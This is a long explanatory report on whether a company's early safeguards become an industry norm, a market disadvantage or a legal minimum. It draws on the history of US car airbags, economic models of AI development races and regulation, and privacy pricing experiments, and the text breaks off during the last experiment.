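# When one company ships safeguards first: industry norm, market disadvantage or legal minimum

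## What the question asks and how a case is judged

A safeguard is a product feature, default setting, restriction or release condition that a company adds to reduce harm to its users or to other people. Examples include seat belts, the prompt that lets a phone's owner refuse tracking, and a chatbot's rule against helping to build weapons. One company usually ships a safeguard before its rivals do, and for a while its product differs from theirs in price, convenience or speed as well as in safety. That company is the careful first mover, even if its rivals sold the product first. Whether its safeguard spreads depends on what rivals, customers and lawmakers do next.

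### Three possible outcomes

The safeguard becomes an industry norm if most of the first mover's main rivals copy it without any law requiring it. The first mover may instead suffer a market disadvantage, losing users, revenue or speed because its rivals lack the safeguard. Some of this loss may come from displacement, which is when users move from a service with the safeguard to one without it. The safeguard becomes a legal minimum if a law or regulator requires it of every firm in the market.

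AI developers already face the first two possibilities, an industry norm and a market disadvantage. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that a firm that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well those measures work over the long term is limited.

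The same safeguard can be a market disadvantage, an industry norm and a legal minimum at different times. A firm may lose money on it for years before buyers start asking for it and rivals adopt it, and a legislature may then require it of the remaining firms. The law can also come before buyers or firms want the safeguard. A verdict on a case therefore needs a date. Car airbags were a commercial failure in 1976, but in 1990 manufacturers were racing to install them.

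### The case test

Five questions place a case at a given date:

1. Who moved first?
2. Who bore the cost: the firm, its users or its rivals?
3. Could buyers see the benefit?
4. Did rivals copy the safeguard, and how soon?
5. Did a gatekeeper or a law step in?

The burdens of a safeguard include more than money. Users may face friction, which is the time, effort, data or function they give up because of the safeguard. The safeguard may also hurt rivals if it cuts into their business but not the first mover's, which gives the first mover a commercial motive as well as a protective one. A gatekeeper is a firm, such as an app store owner, that can impose its rules on other firms' products. It can act without waiting for a legislature, but its rules bind only the firms that need its channel.

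### Externality, hidden quality, network effect and switching cost

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that people use to make intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The victim may never have been a customer, and neither the company nor the paying user bears the full harm. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay extra for a safeguard against it.

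Hidden quality is a different problem, in which the buyer would benefit from the safeguard but cannot check it before buying, and sometimes not afterwards either. For example, two messaging apps may both promise to delete old messages from their servers. Hardly any user can tell which one does, so the app that spends money keeping its promise may earn nothing extra.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful to each person as more people join. A parent may prefer a messenger with strict limits on who can contact a child, but it is of little use if the child's classmates all use another one. A switching cost is whatever a customer gives up by changing supplier. For example, moving to a different make of phone can mean buying apps again and transferring years of photographs. Both can protect or hurt a company that adds a safeguard first. A dominant service can add an irritating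 safeguard and keep most of its users, because leaving would be worse for them, while a newcomer with the same safeguard has to persuade people to go through the trouble of switching. Economists have built formal models of how such forces combine.

### The car airbag in the United States

An airbag is a passive restraint, a device that protects people in a crash without any action on their part. General Motors (GM), which then had about 40% of the US car market, was the first company to sell airbags to the public in any number. It offered them as an option on full-size Cadillacs, Oldsmobiles and Buicks in the 1974 to 1976 model years. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004), a University of California, Davis study for the state's air regulator, reports that GM sold a little over 10,000 of these cars. GM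 had tooled up to make more than 100,000 and had at first expected to sell 300,000 or more. *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977) puts the number of airbag cars on the road at about 11,000, including a trial fleet of Chevrolets.

This was a market disadvantage, and GM and its customers shared the cost. Buyers paid $225 to $315 for the airbag option, which GM said was well below what it cost to make. Why so few people bought it remains in dispute. Dealers blamed the price, but a 1976 *Wall Street Journal* survey of dealers and buyers found that many dealers rarely mentioned the airbag and often talked interested customers out of it. GM pointed to its showroom film and a full-page newspaper advertisement. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing Effort*, which drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers, stressed that a seller must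 first calm the fears and doubts that let people dismiss the device.

Those doubts had a basis, because drivers could not judge an airbag's quality in everyday use. A driver can feel the brakes working every day, but an airbag may sit unused for years and then has to open within milliseconds. Proof was also scarce, and Smith wrote that 400 million miles of driving were still too few for statistically valid conclusions about the safety benefit.

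The law gave GM little help. Justice White (1983) traced its history in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc. v. State Farm*. The Department of Transportation proposed a passive-restraint rule in 1969, adopted one in 1970, suspended it in 1976, issued a new version in 1977 and rescinded that in 1981. The 1977 version let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, which fasten themselves around the occupant. The regulator expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently.

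Manufacturers' main argument was cost, and it was partly circular. Ford estimated that an airbag would cost consumers $828 in 1982 dollars if the company made 200,000, and $235 if nearly every car had one. Airbags were expensive because few cars had them, and a rule that allowed cheaper belts helped keep the number low. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car-safety regulator, argued that firms that believe safety does not sell expect a price disadvantage if they offer it alone. A uniform standard, she said, removes that risk.

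In June 1983 the Court found the rescission arbitrary, in part because the regulator had never considered requiring airbags. A new rule in July 1984 called for passive restraints in 10% of cars for the 1987 model year, rising to 100% for 1990. It still accepted automatic belts but gave manufacturers extra credit for cars with airbags. Abeles and colleagues treat this as the first passive-restraint standard, but the Court's history shows that there were earlier ones and that this was the first to last.

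By then Mercedes-Benz was selling driver airbags as an $800 to $900 option on some 1984 models and showing crash tests in its advertising. Ford offered airbags on two inexpensive cars, the 1987 Tempo and its sister model. It sold 10,000 to 12,000 cars with them in the first year and reportedly lost money on the option even at $815. In 1988 Chrysler announced that all its new cars would have driver airbags by 1990. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had fought the airbag rule in the 1970s as president of Ford, but now appeared in television commercials opposite people who had survived crashes in Chryslers.

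The sales figures that Abeles and colleagues compiled show the turn:

| Model year | New cars sold | With driver airbag | Share with driver airbag | With automatic belts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 10.28 million | 106,789 | 1% | 1.57 million |
| 1989 | 9.77 million | 630,295 | 6% | 3.90 million |
| 1990 | 9.30 million | 2.33 million | 25% | 6.05 million |
| 1991 | 8.18 million | 3.02 million | 37% | 5.10 million |
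| 1992 | 8.21 million | 4.00 million | 49% | 3.80 million |
| 1994 | 8.99 million | 7.24 million | 81% | 0.95 million |
| 1997 | 8.26 million | 8.20 million | 99% | 0 |

Rivals copied quickly once carmakers began competing on airbags. In the 1990 model year, only 6% of the cars Japanese manufacturers sold in the United States had airbags, compared with a third for American firms. Two years later the Japanese manufacturers were ahead, with 54% against 49.5%. In December 1991 Congress made the airbag itself compulsory. The requirement took full effect for passenger cars built from September 1997 and for light trucks built from September 1998.

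On these numbers, airbags had not quite become an industry norm before they became a legal minimum, since just under half of new cars had a driver airbag in the 1992 model year, which was under way when the law passed. The 1984 rule makes the answer less clear, because it required every manufacturer to install something beyond ordinary belts. Abeles and colleagues report two readings. The economists Mannering and Winston called the adoption of airbags a "rational market outcome", and their estimates of what buyers would pay for a driver airbag rose from $331 in 1991 to $512 in 1994. The industry people whom Abeles and colleagues interviewed all said that regulation came first and demand second. Both readings are partly right. Without the rule, manufacturers could have gone on selling cars with ordinary belts. But in 1981, facing a rule that also accepted automatic belts, they had planned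 to use those belts almost everywhere. By 1990, buyers had come to dislike automatic belts and Chrysler had shown that a company could advertise airbags.

Buyers ended up paying most of the cost of airbags, though manufacturers spread it unevenly across models and years, and total car sales hardly suffered. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that critics, some of them in Congress, still blame safety technology for raising the price of new cars. Buyers also did not see every risk. Airbags that opened in minor crashes killed 231 people between 1990 and 2003, 142 of them children or infants. The regulator estimated that airbags had saved 12,776 lives by August 2003.

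How long rivals took to copy a safeguard depends on the starting date and on whether one counts new cars or all cars in use. Nearly all new cars had airbags 23 years after GM's first attempt, but only nine years after Chrysler's announcement. Airbags took longer to spread to all cars in use. Automotive Fleet's *Study Says Automotive Safety Technologies Take Average of 30 Years Before Available* (2012) reports an insurance-industry forecast that frontal airbags would not reach 95% of vehicles in use until 2016. A later report from the same forecasters, the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), still predicts that new safety features will take decades to spread. Software safeguards can spread much faster because a company can update products that people already own.

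### Two limits on the evidence

Famous cases are a biased sample because people mostly write histories of safeguards that succeeded, sometimes after a public failure. Fewer people remember the ignition interlock, which prevented a car from starting until its occupants had fastened their seat belts. Most manufacturers chose it to meet the rules for 1974 models. Many owners disconnected it, and in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring it.

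Safeguards that never reach a customer are harder still to find. Volvo's plan to offer driver airbags on some 1983 models became public, although the company never carried it out. A firm that drops a safeguard in a planning meeting because it expects to lose sales usually leaves no trace, so collections of cases probably understate how often the fear of a market disadvantage decides the outcome. They also miss successes when rivals copy a minor safeguard so fast that nobody records who had it first. Abeles and colleagues concede that case studies like theirs do not generalise.

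The other limit is that nobody sees what would have happened without the safeguard, or without the law. Abeles and colleagues looked at 195 instances in which a car model gained one standard airbag, and found that the model's annual sales rose by an average of 1,042 cars. Across all the model changes they studied, sales fell by an average of 2,254. These figures don't establish that airbags sold cars, because results varied enormously from model to model, and GM, for one, put airbags first in new and heavily redesigned models, which might well have sold better anyway.

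Anti-lock brakes give a rough idea of how widely airbags would have spread without a mandate. They appeared on ordinary cars in the same years as airbags, and no rule required them. By 2001 they had levelled off at under 70% of the cars sold by Detroit's three big manufacturers and about half of Japanese manufacturers' US sales. GM then stopped fitting them as standard on most of its 2003 models to save about $160 a vehicle. Abeles and colleagues infer that airbags would probably not have reached every car without regulation. The comparison is loose, since anti-lock brakes generally cost more and do a different job.

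Researchers can better estimate a safeguard's effect when it applies to one group but not to a similar one. They can then compare the change in the first group with the change in the second, a method called difference-in-differences. Apple's 2021 rule that iPhone apps must ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites allows this comparison, with Android users as the second group.

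## Economic models of competition over safeguards

A short calculation shows what decides whether a safeguard pays for the firm that ships it first. Suppose a company adds a safeguard that its rivals lack. Its gain over a year is

m(a − s) − k + qD

Here m is the profit margin per user, a is the number of users the safeguard attracts, s is the number who leave because of friction, and k is the cost of running the safeguard. In the last term, q is the chance that customers, a gatekeeper or a law make rivals adopt the safeguard too, and D is what the first mover gains if they do.

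Take some invented numbers: a margin of 10, 5 users attracted, 20 lost, a running cost of 50 and a gain of 500 if rivals have to follow. The firm loses 15 users on balance, which costs it 150, and it spends another 50 on the safeguard. It is 200 worse off if nobody follows, so it breaks even when q is 200/500, or 0.4. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Loss if nobody follows | Break-even chance |
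|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.4 |
| Friction drives away 10 users instead of 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| The safeguard attracts 15 users instead of 5 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Running cost of 100 instead of 50 | 250 | 0.5 |
| Margin of 20 instead of 10 | 350 | 0.7 |
| Gain of 250 instead of 500 if rivals follow | 200 | 0.8 |

As long as more users leave than arrive, a firm that earns more from each user loses more by adding the safeguard. Beyond certain points, rivals' choices no longer affect whether the safeguard is profitable. It pays for itself if it attracts 25 users, even if no rival follows, and it loses money if friction drives away more than 50, even if rivals are certain to follow.

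The calculation treats its inputs as fixed, but in a real market they depend on what buyers can see and how rivals respond. Economists have built models to try to explain these inputs, and the models differ most in their predictions of rivals' responses.

### Hidden quality

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the used-car market, *The Market for "Lemons"*, explains why a safeguard may attract almost no buyers. Only the seller knows whether a car is sound, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and withdraw. The average quality of the remaining cars falls, and buyers offer even less.

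Safeguards can disappear from a market in the same way. Suppose half the apps are safe and worth 10 to a buyer, while the rest are careless and worth 4. A safe app costs 8 to supply and a careless one costs 3. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most 7, the average value. A careful firm would lose 1 on each sale at that price, so it stops selling safe apps. Only careless apps remain, and the price falls to 4. Buyers would have paid 9 for an app they knew to be safe, which would have given the careful firm a profit of 1 per sale.

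*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this reasoning to AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of aviation software themselves, and they will have similar trouble with complex machine-learning models, whose decisions are hard to explain.

Users notice a safeguard's friction the first time they meet it, but they may never notice the harm it prevented, so the firm loses users without attracting any. A trustworthy outside test could change that by making the safeguard's benefit visible, without any change to the product.

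### Races for a single prize

Some models leave out customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

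Suppose there are n teams, none of them knows anyone's capability, and all have chosen the same safety level. One team considers lowering its level by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth e times the safety level, since either AI would succeed with the same probability and the team prefers its own by e.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. This costs it ε/n.

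No team gains by changing its safety level when the two effects are equal. This happens at a level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and e is how much they mind losing, or at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, both choose full safety.

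Better information makes this race more dangerous. For the same two teams, the formulas give a two-in-three chance of disaster, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut precautions. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes full precautions only if it is at least e ahead of the second team. More teams usually add to the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams.

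In this model, a company that ships safeguards first only lowers its chance of winning. This follows from the assumptions that there is one prize and that nobody earns anything before someone wins it.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added income in every round, alongside a large final prize. Simulated developers who skip precautions save money and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains, and they may earn nothing in a round if they are caught. Developers then tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

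When the prize is near and large, the outcome depends on how likely a setback is. If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, everyone does better under safe conduct once the chance of a setback exceeds 33%, but safe conduct spreads by itself only above 78%. Between those figures, a rule would help because each developer gains by being careless, although all of them would be better off careful. Above 78% a rule would have no effect, and below 33% it would reduce the benefits to society, as the model measures them.

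When the prize is far off, the income from each round matters more, and careful developers usually win if setbacks or detection are likely enough. A consumer service that relies on monthly subscriptions looks more like this long race than the short one. The thresholds for "likely enough" come from simulated players, though researchers have also run a race with volunteers in the laboratory.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

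The model also has a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has more to spend on safety.

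If one company in this race moves first and convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its rivals should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. Without a convincing commitment, rivals would have no reason to slow down, because the company could quietly speed up again.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption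 taken from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. The comparison between one firm's restraint and a common rule is therefore more useful than the percentages.

The effect of a common rule also depends on what it limits. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6%, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by going faster. The race slows to the coordinated pace if all laboratories publish their capability findings at once, since nobody can then get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that information raised the danger, but in their model teams learned only how strong their rivals were and could not use those rivals' discoveries.

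### An entrant under less scrutiny

A large firm can also lose ground because the public holds it to a higher standard than a newcomer. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent and an entrant that each train a linear regression, a simple statistical method, on labelled examples. A firm can label each example with the most useful answer or the safest one. It seeks the best performance it can get while keeping unsafe behaviour within a limit, beyond which its reputation suffers.

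The central assumption is that the incumbent's limit is tighter. Regulators pay more attention to large developers, and failures are more likely to be discovered in a service with many users. Buyers care only about performance, so the entrant can compete as soon as its model performs as well as the incumbent's. The entry threshold is the number of training examples the entrant needs to reach that performance.

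In the simplest case the incumbent has unlimited data and the entrant has no safety limit at all. Up to a constant, the entry threshold is then

(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

where L measures how far apart the most useful and the safest answers are, τ is the amount of unsafe behaviour the incumbent can get away with, and ν is the rate at which errors shrink as a firm adds data. The threshold is finite whenever τ is smaller than L. An incumbent that has to train partly towards the safest answers keeps a performance loss that more data cannot remove, and the entrant only has to get its own errors below that loss.

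Jagadeesan and colleagues set ν to 0.34, a value other researchers measured on language models, which makes the exponent about −5.9. Halving the difference between the two square roots therefore means the entrant needs roughly 59 times as much data. A large incumbent stays almost as well protected as before if its safeguard hardly affects performance, but entry becomes much easier if the safeguard often interferes with useful answers.

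The advantage shrinks when the incumbent has limited data. If the incumbent's dataset is small, the entrant needs about as much data as the incumbent has. In a middle range, a tenfold increase in the incumbent's data multiplies the entrant's requirement by only about 5.6, and beyond that range the requirement stops rising. An entrant with its own safety limit can enter the market with finite data as long as its limit is looser than the incumbent's, but it needs more data as the two limits get closer.

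Jagadeesan and colleagues present this result as a reason to worry less about monopoly, but it also means that a careful incumbent has a market disadvantage, which equal scrutiny would remove. The model probably overstates the problem for consumer products, since none of its buyers prefers the safer product.

### When safety earns money

Askell and colleagues write that customers, liability law and regulation can make a firm bear the cost of the harm it causes. Customers can do this if they and the firm both know the risks, if they prefer safer products and act on that preference, and if the firm expects to deal with them again. The firm then loses sales and reputation after a failure, and courts can also order it to pay damages. In the opening calculation, liability works like a negative running cost, because the safeguard reduces what the firm pays victims.

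The three authors, who were all affiliated with OpenAI, thought these incentives were weaker for AI companies than in most industries. But they also doubted that a company loses much by being slow. Firms that enter a market later can benefit from the leader's research and know more about what customers and regulators want. If development has no end point, a company with a long lead has little reason to trade safety for speed.

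Where being first matters, Askell and colleagues treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every firm wants the whole industry to be careful but none wants to be careful alone. Firms are more likely to cooperate if they trust one another, all gain a lot when everyone is careful, and all suffer when nobody cooperates. They are also more likely to cooperate if each loses little when others don't reciprocate and gains little by cheating. In the opening example, the firm loses 200 if nobody follows. A firm can limit that loss by making its safeguard conditional on what its rivals do, as some AI laboratories have done in their safety policies.

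*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model in which competition can push firms towards more safety without any cooperation. One company supplies a language model, and several firms build products on it. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancellation damages the agency's reputation, so both the agencies and the supplier may pay for extra safety training.

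A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and takes some of those sales from other firms. The firm profits from the sales it takes, but the industry as a whole does not, so each firm invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The size of the effect depends on how many firms there are and how similar their products are. With five firms and products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's equations imply that each firm values a given cut in its accident costs about 2.3 times as highly as the industry does.

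The supplier has the opposite problem and may invest too little in safety training, even though the agencies would together be willing to pay it for more. Its training helps every agency, but it bargains over fees with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit.

These results depend on firms bearing the cost of accidents. If the harm falls on outsiders who can neither sue a firm nor damage its reputation, firms gain nothing by preventing it. Even if firms invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit, that may still be too little for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds profits to the benefits consumers get from the products, but leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Each firm also invests less in safety when it has more competitors, because it has less profit to protect. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main concern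 of the race models. A firm could compete to make its chatbot polite and still take reckless risks in the race to build the most powerful model.

### Why a weak rule can make products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak legal minimum can make matters worse when the market provides too little safety. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In the simplest version, both companies can add to the product's safety, revenue depends only on safety, and the companies share that revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution.

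Suppose the developer and the specialist share revenue equally and all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5, and earns a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. The developer can now contribute nothing, because the law will force the specialist to provide all the safety. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005.

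The developer could also have contributed nothing before the rule, but it would have lost money. The specialist would still have added only 0.25, so the finished product would have been much less safe and revenue would have fallen. The rule removes that loss. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the minimum itself, so safety falls by at most about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

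In Tsoy's model, a minimum below the level the market already provides changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and to their not directly modelling bargaining or competition among the downstream firms. The equations suggest a more specific reason: Tsoy's downstream firms have a target for the total amount of safety training and make up the difference themselves if the supplier does less. Requiring these firms to do what they would have done anyway therefore gives the supplier no new opportunity. Laufer and colleagues' specialist, however, adds the same amount whatever it receives, unless the law requires more.

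One could test which economic model fits a real market by checking whether, when a model developer weakens its built-in protections, the companies that build on its model add enough of their own to compensate. If they do, a weak rule on those companies is probably harmless, but otherwise it could give the developer an excuse to do less.

Some rules help in both models. In Tsoy's, a minimum above the market level raises safety, although a very strict one could lead firms to stop using the supplier's AI model or drive the supplier out of the market. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the regulator can instead require 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product. Safety then doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would prefer to agree on these levels themselves, but neither could trust the other to keep to them. The law makes the levels binding,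 so companies in this position have a reason to ask for regulation.

### Firms that want their own safeguard made law

A company may also ask for regulation to hurt its competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways a dominant firm can do this kind of harm. It can price below cost, losing money immediately in the hope of recovering it after competitors leave, or it can raise its competitors' costs. Competitors with higher costs produce less even if they stay in the market, so the dominant firm can charge more or sell more straight away. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

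This pays if the price the dominant firm can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Consider a dominant firm with half the market, where a 1% rise in price lowers total demand by 1% and raises the smaller firms' supply by 1%. The model implies that a standard that adds $3 to the cost of the smaller firms' last unit lets the dominant firm raise its price by $1. The standard is then worth supporting if complying costs the dominant firm less than $1 a unit. A careful first mover often meets that condition easily, because it has already paid to develop the safeguard.

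A standard can raise rivals' costs and still benefit the public. Higher costs usually mean higher prices, but Salop and Scheffman allow that consumers may gain if the measure also makes the product worth more to them. A safeguard may do this, so the first mover's motive is weak evidence of whether the rule is good.

Other firms add safeguards to prevent a law from being passed. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that consumers have to spend time and money to influence politics. Suppose a strict law would be worth 30 to consumers and a campaign for it would cost them 10. If firms voluntarily provide a benefit of 21, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost. The firms then provide less than the law would have required, but consumers are also better off, because they have 21 without a campaign instead of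 20 after paying for one. The paper's 1999 version sets out the conditions under which everyone gains.

The same reasoning changes the opening calculation, in which a firm loses 200 a year on its safeguard. That firm might also face a law that would cost it 1,000. Lowering the chance of that law by 20 percentage points would then cover the cost of the safeguard, even if no rival ever adopts one.

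Maxwell and colleagues also used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when membership rose. This fits the theory, but customers and employees in places where more people join such groups may also press firms directly.

Experiments provide more direct evidence that voluntary measures can weaken the demand for law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in *American Political Science Review*, tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A first mover that wants to avoid a law therefore has a reason to recruit its rivals, but they may prefer to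 let it pay for safeguards that help the whole industry avoid regulation.

Vincenzo Denicolò's 2008 model of environmental over-compliance leads to the opposite result. A regulator would like to set a strict rule if compliance is cheap, but only the firms know what it costs. A firm with low costs can do more than the law requires to show the regulator that a strict rule is affordable. The regulator then tightens the law, which hurts competitors with higher costs more than it hurts that firm. The signal works only if over-compliance is too expensive for a high-cost firm to imitate. The same voluntary safeguard can therefore discourage a law in one model and lead to a stricter one in the other, depending largely on whether the public is deciding if a law is worth fighting for or a regulator is deciding how strict to make it.

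A law in one place can also change what firms do elsewhere. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions, which other states later adopted. A manufacturer that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to design a product that complies. It then has less reason to oppose the same rule at home, and may even support it because it would burden competitors that sell only locally.

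The legal scholar Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (article 2012, book 2020) describes how European Union rules can spread even if no other government copies them. A company may apply them worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper to run than several. Bradford says this requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, a willingness to set strict ones, a regulated target that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and a product that is costly to split into regional versions. The last condition is doubtful for software, because a company can often switch a setting on in one country and leave it off in another, whereas a carmaker has to build a separate model. Software safeguards should spread across borders mainly when they are part of a product's basic design, or when treating users differently would be expensive or embarrassing.

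### Predictions that separate the models

Several of these models predict that at first one company ships a safeguard and its rivals do not, but their predictions differ after that.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality | Buyers move to the safer product once a trusted test identifies it | Informed buyers still leave because of friction |
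| Race for a prize | Firms cut precautions when a close rival catches up, even if their customers are loyal | Precautions stay the same as the lead shrinks |
| Unequal scrutiny | Smaller entrants gain most in the uses that the incumbent's safeguard restricts | Entrants under equally strict scrutiny gain just as much |
| Reputation and liability | Firms that pay for accidents invest more, and higher fines increase the investment | Investment does not respond to who pays |
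| Raising rivals' costs | The first mover backs a rule that it already meets cheaply, and prices rise | It backs a rule that costs it more than its rivals |
| Forestalling a law | Safeguards appear when a bill looks likely to pass and weaken when it fails | Firms keep improving them after the threat has gone |
| Signalling to a regulator | The regulator tightens the rule after a firm shows that compliance is cheap | Regulators take the safeguard as a reason to leave the law alone |
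| Spread across borders | Firms extend the safeguard to countries that do not require it, especially if separate versions are expensive | Firms switch it off at the border |

A company's call for regulation is particularly hard to interpret. The company may want to burden its competitors, or it may want a common rule because, as Bueno de Mesquita suggests in UChicago News, such a rule would ease the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Its willingness to accept the same burden as its rivals doesn't show which motive it has, because, as Salop and Scheffman point out, equal cost increases can raise profits throughout an industry if newcomers find it hard to enter. The details of the proposal are better evidence. A company that only wants to ease the competitive pressure should accept any effective safeguard, while one that wants to burden its rivals has reason to insist on the version it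 already sells.

Hidden quality and friction are easier to tell apart. An experimenter can offer the same product to two groups, explain the safeguard to only one, and see whether the explanation makes people willing to pay more or put up with the inconvenience.

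## Experiments on buyers and on competitors

Most experiments on whether buyers reward a safer seller study privacy, because two shops can sell the same product while treating their customers' data differently. The more private shop is like a company that ships safeguards first, and it gains only if enough shoppers will pay more to buy from it.

### Paying more for a private shop

Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, asked people in Pittsburgh to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator online with their own credit cards. They chose the vibrator because an earlier survey had shown that people worried about buying such things online. Each item cost about $15, and the researchers paid each participant $45 and let them keep what they didn't spend, so choosing a more expensive shop left them with less money. *Information Systems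 Research* published the study in 2011.

Participants found the shops through a search engine that listed the cheapest one first, and that shop had no privacy rating. Each shop after it had a better rating and charged roughly 25 cents more than the one before. Buying from a highly rated shop added 3% to 5% to the price of the batteries and 7% to 10% to the price of the vibrator.

The 48 participants formed three groups of 16. One group saw no ratings, and another saw the privacy ratings as a row of green boxes. The third group saw the same boxes, but the researchers told them that they showed how accessible the site was to people with poor sight, which hardly anyone in the group cared about when shopping.

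| What shoppers saw | Batteries bought from a rated shop | Vibrators bought from a rated shop | Average price of batteries | Average price of vibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 11% | 16% | $14.64 | $15.26 |
| Boxes labelled as accessibility | 25% | 28% | $14.69 | $15.30 |
| Boxes labelled as privacy | 79% | 67% | $15.23 | $15.88 |

Shoppers who saw privacy ratings paid about 60 cents more for each item than those who saw none. The rating boxes alone had little effect, so shoppers were responding to what the boxes meant, as the hidden-quality model predicts.

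The result applies to a narrow group, however. The researchers screened out the 12.5% of applicants who were least concerned about privacy. Each group had only 16 people, and the largest premium they faced was small. The cheapest shop was always listed first, so some people in the groups without privacy ratings may simply have clicked on the first result.

Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch got a very different result in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy* (2010; published in *Economics Letters* in 2012). They invited 225 students at the Technical University of Berlin to buy a DVD from one of two fictitious branches of the same retailer. The purchases were real. Both order forms required a name, postal address and email address. The "Frankfurt" form also asked for date of birth and monthly income, while the "Cologne" form asked for year of birth and favourite colour. Every student received €6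 for attending and a €7 discount on any DVD.

When DVDs cost one euro less in Frankfurt, 39 of 42 buyers chose Frankfurt. When prices were equal, 15 bought from Frankfurt and 17 from Cologne. Only one student left out their income, and the rest gave plausible figures, so the students don't seem to have protected themselves by lying.

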